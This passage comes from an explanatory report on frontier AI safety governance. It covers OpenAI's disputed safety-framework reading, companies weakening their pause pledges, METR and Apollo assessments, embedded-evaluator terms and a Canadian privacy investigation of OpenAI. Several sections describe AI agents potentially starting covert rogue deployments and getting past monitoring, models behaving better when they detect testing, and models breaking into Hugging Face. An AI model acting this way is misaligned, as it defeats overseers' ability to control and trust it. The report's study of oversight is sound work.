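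In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment (a model acting harmfully on its own initiative) "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by its own staff. That column has no further condition. In the risks column, however, OpenAI says the danger of a model bypassing the company's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction.

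OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity for the first time. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule out that it was that capable, though it had no definitive proof.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the required misalignment safeguards, violating both its own framework and SB 53. OpenAI had extensive safeguards against misuse by customers, but it acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

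OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It said it had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the text. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company could make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. This suggests that OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by giving evidence that a model lacks autonomy, but could not skip the requirement for that reason. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher. OpenAI's reading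 still makes some sense, because the only misalignment danger in that row of the table depends on autonomy, and the safeguard might be needed only when that danger exists.

Whether the model had long-range autonomy is a separate question, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure this. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. The other evidence in the system card points both ways:

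- OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance on simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, a security company, gave it a harder set of attacks with many stages, and it solved none of them.

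OpenAI may well have been right that the model fell short of its definition, but it couldn't prove this. The Midas Project argues that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

California has not announced any finding on the matter. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its later public actions arose from the Hugging Face break-in. It opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

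California sued OpenAI in mid-November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations, and the department says the case is about "cybersecurity incidents", not the February release.

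### What happened to the promises to pause?

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises in their frameworks to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous. The panel described the changes as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

Anthropic made the clearest break with its published commitments. Gallagher describes its old policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause when Anthropic couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

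Anthropic gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his reason implies that a strict promise can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy.

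OpenAI made a subtler change. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, let it continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was High or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this means OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards, although another part of the document also requires them to work during development.

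The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would achieve less in that case, because the rival would already have raised the risk to the world. To relax them, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

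Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was looser. The company would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Axios doesn't quote either company's new wording or give its reasons, so the claim that they have retreated rests on the panel's judgement.

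OpenAI's promise was tested in August 2026. Critics had already told Fortune (2026) that a model involved in the Hugging Face break-in seemed to have reached the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached it too. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

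OpenAI clearly did slow down, and it estimated that its new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But it never stopped all work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls after the two-week pause. That would be consistent with its promise to "halt further development" only if it had already specified safeguards that met its Critical standard. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders can't tell from its two announcements exactly when it had met the condition for continuing development, so an auditor would have to mark the promise as unverifiable.

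### Does revising a promise openly count as breaking it?

The companies never said their frameworks were permanent, and OpenAI calls its own a "living document". SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. Even Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law lets a company choose its own plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". By that standard, Anthropic didn't break its promise in February 2026, because it withdrew the promise and explained why.

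A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company will most want to revise the promise. Gallagher cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. By then, other people may have relied on the promise. California's legislators, for instance, built SB 53 around frameworks that companies had already written voluntarily.

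Companies made the Seoul commitments to governments, so a company that drops its pause pledge has still told those governments that it won't develop a model whose risks it can't keep below an intolerable level. This may not constrain the company much, since each company decides what level is intolerable and could raise its limit.

A fair auditor would judge a company's conduct by the version of its policy in force at the time, and record any revision separately. By that standard, OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex looks worse than Anthropic's rewrite, because Anthropic changed its policy before acting under the new version. OpenAI announced its narrower reading of its framework in the document released with the model, and left it to future versions of the framework to correct the text.

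### Can anyone breach a vague framework?

Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company's leaders decide what is sufficient, so an outsider would struggle to show that they were wrong. The framework's procedural commitments are much more specific. OpenAI promises to compile a report on a model's capabilities before deployment and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. An auditor with access to the company's files could easily check whether that report exists and when the group received it.

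A numerical limit helps, but xAI had an exact one and still argued that it didn't apply. To be checkable, a safety commitment also has to specify which models it covers, who measures the result, and what happens if the model fails.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more than its requirement that companies follow their safety frameworks, because a company whose framework is too vague to breach can still violate the ban by misleading people about what it does. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but none has yet decided whether to treat a safety framework the same way.

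Some people think the law is right to leave the content to companies. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but thinks companies shouldn't either, and points to accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gallagher thinks auditing alone wouldn't help much because Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass.

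SB 53 may even encourage companies to write vague commitments, which probably won't cost them anything. Graders such as SaferAI give companies credit for precise commitments, but breaking one can now cost a company up to $1 million each time.

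## What have outside assessors found inside the companies, and on whose terms?

Outside assessors who have seen AI companies' private evidence have so far agreed that the models they examined posed a low risk of catastrophe. They were less convinced by the arguments the companies published for that conclusion. Most of these findings come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the companies controlled much of what METR could see and publish.

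### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, each giving auditors more access than the level below. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What remains on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | The company's statements are true, its staff do what its documents describe, and it has no undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
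| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data and internal safety discussions, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
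| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, and buildings at short notice | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers had never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer secretly trained a model on data it had promised not to use, an AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly miss it, because auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would see some records of computing use, but the company could leave the secret run out of them. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the company's total computing power with its declared training runs and notice a large amount unaccounted for. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company was trying to cheat and would look for even fairly small hidden runs, using methods such as unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

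The lower levels can reveal a lot. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. The auditor also reads the records of a release decision to see whether staff followed the policy, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be able to work at AAL-2 by mid-2026, but not at the top two levels before 2027. They concede that some other fields would not count AAL-1 as an audit.

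### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It removes some material from the public versions but has let METR read the private ones. In a 2025 pilot, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance, and that the evidence was clear and reasonably complete. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

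METR was more critical in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that nobody had asked the model to take. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so METR suspected they had missed more.

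METR was also more confident because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a company can't rely on it when deciding whether to release the next one.

In May METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, from Anthropic's February risk report, that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

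METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. An updated version of the review lists some of the private material METR received, such as a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic prepared revisions of both 2026 reports, and METR reviewed those too. But METR recommends its reviews of the original versions, which stops a company from earning a clean verdict by correcting mistakes the assessor pointed out.

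These reviews are closest to AAL-1. METR read more internal documents than that level requires, but it mostly checked Anthropic's reasoning and had to trust much of the underlying data.

### AI agents at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered the month from 16 February.

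METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security measures. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

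The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could have private information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

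Any company could also have withdrawn from the exercise without METR telling the public. This is a serious weakness, because a company that expected a bad result could have left. Readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process, or whether the four that finished are typical.

In separate exercises, METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents.

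### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined private data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

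METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

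METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work.

Readers can't check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

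Anthropic said it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to competitors and might intensify a race that Anthropic wants to slow down. But the redactions made the result much harder to judge. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

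This assessment came closest to AAL-2 of any METR has published. Its duration, interviews and internal records fit that level, but METR was investigating a single question. An AAL-2 auditor would also check the company's safety practices more broadly.

### What the private version said

METR used the same access to check part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

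Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

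The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed. Anthropic had the right to redact any private information from METR's review, so it deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

### Do companies act on what assessors find?

An assessment can be accurate and still change nothing. The best evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which a research centre at Harvard published in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and narrowed them down:

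- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers could not find a specific and proportionate response by the company.

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, a model change or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the evaluation. Companies did this for 25 findings. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but took binding action in only one case.

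The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluation, would count as not responding. Companies have reasons to keep quiet. Crediting an outsider means admitting that the flaw existed, and describing a safeguard in detail can help attackers get around it. Still, a customer who reads about a dangerous flaw usually has no way to find out whether the company fixed it.

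Stephen Casper, the study's first-listed author, also co-wrote the paper that proposed the assurance levels, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny. Drawing on how food, drugs, energy, transport and finance are regulated, the researchers also call for stronger scrutiny, with formal rules on how companies respond to findings and how someone verifies the response.

### The promise of employee-like access

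After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside assessors had usually received a model only shortly before its release.

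Apollo Research adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. These risks can depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An assessor who sees only the model can't judge that monitoring or those procedures.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also announced that outside evaluators would get permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the newsletter writer Brittney Ball (2026) took this as an admission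 that a long report can still be incomplete.

Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on the day Amodei's essay came out, and within days OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

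A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

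Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the negotiations were changing quickly, so the companies' demands in October may not match what they finally agreed to. But one source told Reuters that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This conflict was clear in METR's work at Anthropic, where the most sensitive evidence about how fast the company was moving was also the most informative.

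### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
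| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

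Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

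Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

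Conversations with employees matter because assessors can only request documents they know to ask for. An employee might mention a failed test or a worrying incident that nobody had thought to disclose. But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee who wanted to criticise the company.

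Apollo Research also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable because a casual remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some power to keep accurate remarks out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

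OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for running the pilots voluntarily, but that the pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

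### Apollo Research's complaint

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo Research and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

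The two November announcements help explain the disagreement but don't settle it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described an assessment that would cover training, testing and internal use, "with scoped rules of access". OpenAI divided the work into two stages and promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first. If OpenAI meant its narrow reading to apply only to the first stage, each side could be partly right. But according to Meinke, OpenAI applied it to the whole assessment, which would be hard to reconcile with either announcement.

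Apollo Research could raise the dispute publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That is a clear advantage over METR's spring exercise, which a company could have left without anyone hearing about it. If Apollo Research never answers its main question, the public will still know why.

A four-month assessment with access to training records and internal models looks like AAL-2, but if Meinke is right about the scope, the assessment would be much narrower than that level requires.

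### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish?

Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but rules made by outsiders constrain both sides, though audits still sometimes fail. In the United States, a listed company must have its accounts audited. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A company that changes its auditor must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor.

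In AI, assessors have to negotiate similar protections one contract at a time. METR's statements about redactions are a little like a financial auditor's qualified opinion, and Apollo Research's right to describe the limits of its work serves a similar purpose. But a company can choose an assessor who doesn't ask for these protections.

Anthropic has suggested that the law should require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reports, and that a rating and assignment system should stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and a body to oversee the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

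METR and Transluce already refuse payment for their embedded work, but they are still under pressure because they need the companies to invite them back. METR's account of its spring exercise is good evidence that this pressure matters, because METR admitted softening its approach to keep good relations. It took no company's money for its later work at Anthropic, but it still needed to be invited. A legal right of access would probably do more for assessors' independence than changing who pays them.

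The companies have the strongest case for keeping secret the details that a thief or competitor could use, such as training methods or security weaknesses. Checking assessors for conflicts of interest is also sensible, especially as METR has run pilots with at least five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a company that can veto individual assessors could use that power to keep out its critics.

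Keeping an assessor's conclusions secret, as well as the evidence, is harder to justify. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, even though some of the worst risks may arise before release. OpenAI may reasonably want to avoid revealing an unreleased product, but it could ask Transluce to delay publication until the product is out. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator would be the better safeguard, since a board is part of the company being assessed.

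### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping this promise.

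The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

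The December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) says companies face no penalty for missing the December date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported around the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Under the published deadlines, a company could meet the December requirement by signing a contract that lets the company decide what the auditor sees and what the public reads.

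## What have privacy regulators found in the way models are trained?

In May 2026 four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained the early models behind ChatGPT, by collecting far too much personal data from the web and using it without valid consent. Italy's regulator fined the company €15 million in 2024, partly over training, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy no longer had the authority to impose it. The court did not consider whether the training was lawful.

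### Privacy principles and scraped web pages

Privacy laws differ between countries, but most share a few principles, and scraping (automatically copying web pages in bulk) is hard to reconcile with any of them. Suppose that in 2012 a woman wrote on a public forum that her brother, whom she named, was being treated for depression, and that ten years later a developer copied the page to train a model.

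The developer needs a legal justification for using the brother's data. In Canada this is usually consent, but the brother never consented, and the developer has no practical way to ask him. The EU's GDPR also accepts other justifications, including "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate aim and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh its own.

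A company should also collect only the data it needs. Training a model may require examples of how people talk about depression, but it doesn't require the information that this particular man had it. The data should be accurate too, but the sister may have been wrong. Even if she was right, the model may generate other false claims about him.

The brother has a right to see the data a company holds about him, and often to have it corrected or deleted. The developer would have to find one post among trillions of words, then deal with a model that has already learned from it. Finally, the company is accountable for the data and must be able to show how it handled these problems.

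### The Canadian investigation

The case began in April 2023 with a complaint to Canada's federal privacy commissioner that OpenAI had used someone's personal data without consent. A month later the commissioner replaced that case with an investigation run jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes the findings, and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports them at much greater length. The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation started.

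The three provincial regulators can issue binding orders, but the federal commissioner can only make recommendations. The four drew their evidence from OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its employees, and their own tests of ChatGPT, which ran from November 2023 to May 2024. They also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations.

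Because of that refusal, the regulators couldn't directly check how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. This makes their favourable conclusions about newer safeguards less certain, since those rest largely on the company's own account. Their criticisms are less affected, because many rest on things OpenAI admitted, such as which websites it had not filtered out.

OpenAI also argued that Canadian law didn't apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators disagreed, because OpenAI had used Canadians' data to build a product that it then offered in Canada, and it still had the data.

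### What the regulators found on each issue

The first of the investigation's seven issues was whether OpenAI had an appropriate purpose and collected only what it needed. The regulators accepted that developing a chatbot was an appropriate purpose, but found the collection of web data too broad. According to OpenAI, more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. OpenAI had removed some categories, such as pornography and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details about people, but not social media or websites aimed at children.

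OpenAI replied that the personal data was incidental, that it did not build profiles of individuals, and that models need casual conversation to learn how people really use language. It also said there was no less intrusive way to build such capable models. It cited as evidence a Google experiment in which a strict privacy technique produced a model about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

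The regulators answered that OpenAI had since built a filter to mask personal data, so less intrusive methods would have been available with "innovation and forethought". This argument is weak, because a filter that worked in 2025 might not have been feasible when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. But OpenAI didn't need new technology to leave out websites aimed at children.

OpenAI argued that people who put information on the open web had implicitly consented to its use. It cited the benefits of AI, the impossibility of contacting everyone, and the notice in its privacy policy. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators held that a company generally needs express consent if the data is sensitive or people wouldn't expect the use. The training data inevitably included health problems, political opinions and information about children. People who posted years before ChatGPT existed could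 not have expected to help train it, and some of the data about them came from other people's posts.

The same three regulators found that OpenAI should also have obtained express consent to train on users' chats, although all four accepted that this training was useful and proportionate. OpenAI told new account holders about it once, and told people without an account only after they had sent their first message. OpenAI said that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023, but this is weak evidence of what users wanted, because until April 2024 users who turned training off in their settings also lost their chat history.

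The third issue was openness. OpenAI's privacy information was easy to find and mostly in plain language, but readers might not have learned from it that their own blog or forum posts could become training data. OpenAI agreed to publish a blog post for Canadians and, within three months, a fuller explanation of its sources.

OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but not on what they said about individuals. It told the regulators there was no concrete evidence of a systemic problem with personal data, which is a poor defence because it hadn't measured this. OpenAI has since added web search with links to sources, and it tests newer models on factual questions, including some about people. Some of these tests use biographies of notable figures, which won't reveal much about how often a model is wrong about a private person.

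The fifth issue was people's right to see, correct and delete their data. The files users could download about themselves were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. For training data, OpenAI gave people access only if it could verify that the information related uniquely to them. Someone with a common name would learn only whether that name appeared. OpenAI said it was extremely difficult to link unstructured text to particular people. The regulators accepted this, but thought a company that had collected so much data with so few limits should do more. OpenAI promised to make the downloads more readable within six months.

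OpenAI had also released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data. It kept scraped text for "as long as necessary" to train successive models, with no fixed time limit. It now has formal retention schedules and says it keeps retired datasets only as a historical benchmark for scientific purposes.

On the last issue, accountability, the regulators drew on the earlier ones to criticise OpenAI for launching ChatGPT before it had measured the accuracy of personal data or settled a retention policy. They quoted one of its co-founders, who said factuality had been the company's biggest concern before launch because "the model likes to fabricate things". OpenAI went ahead after "limited evaluations" suggested that the models were somewhat more factual and safer than others.

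OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects.

### Why the four regulators reached different conclusions

The federal commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its changes would be enough if it kept its promises. The commissioner accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, because the new filter would remove much of the personal data and people now know more about how companies train AI.

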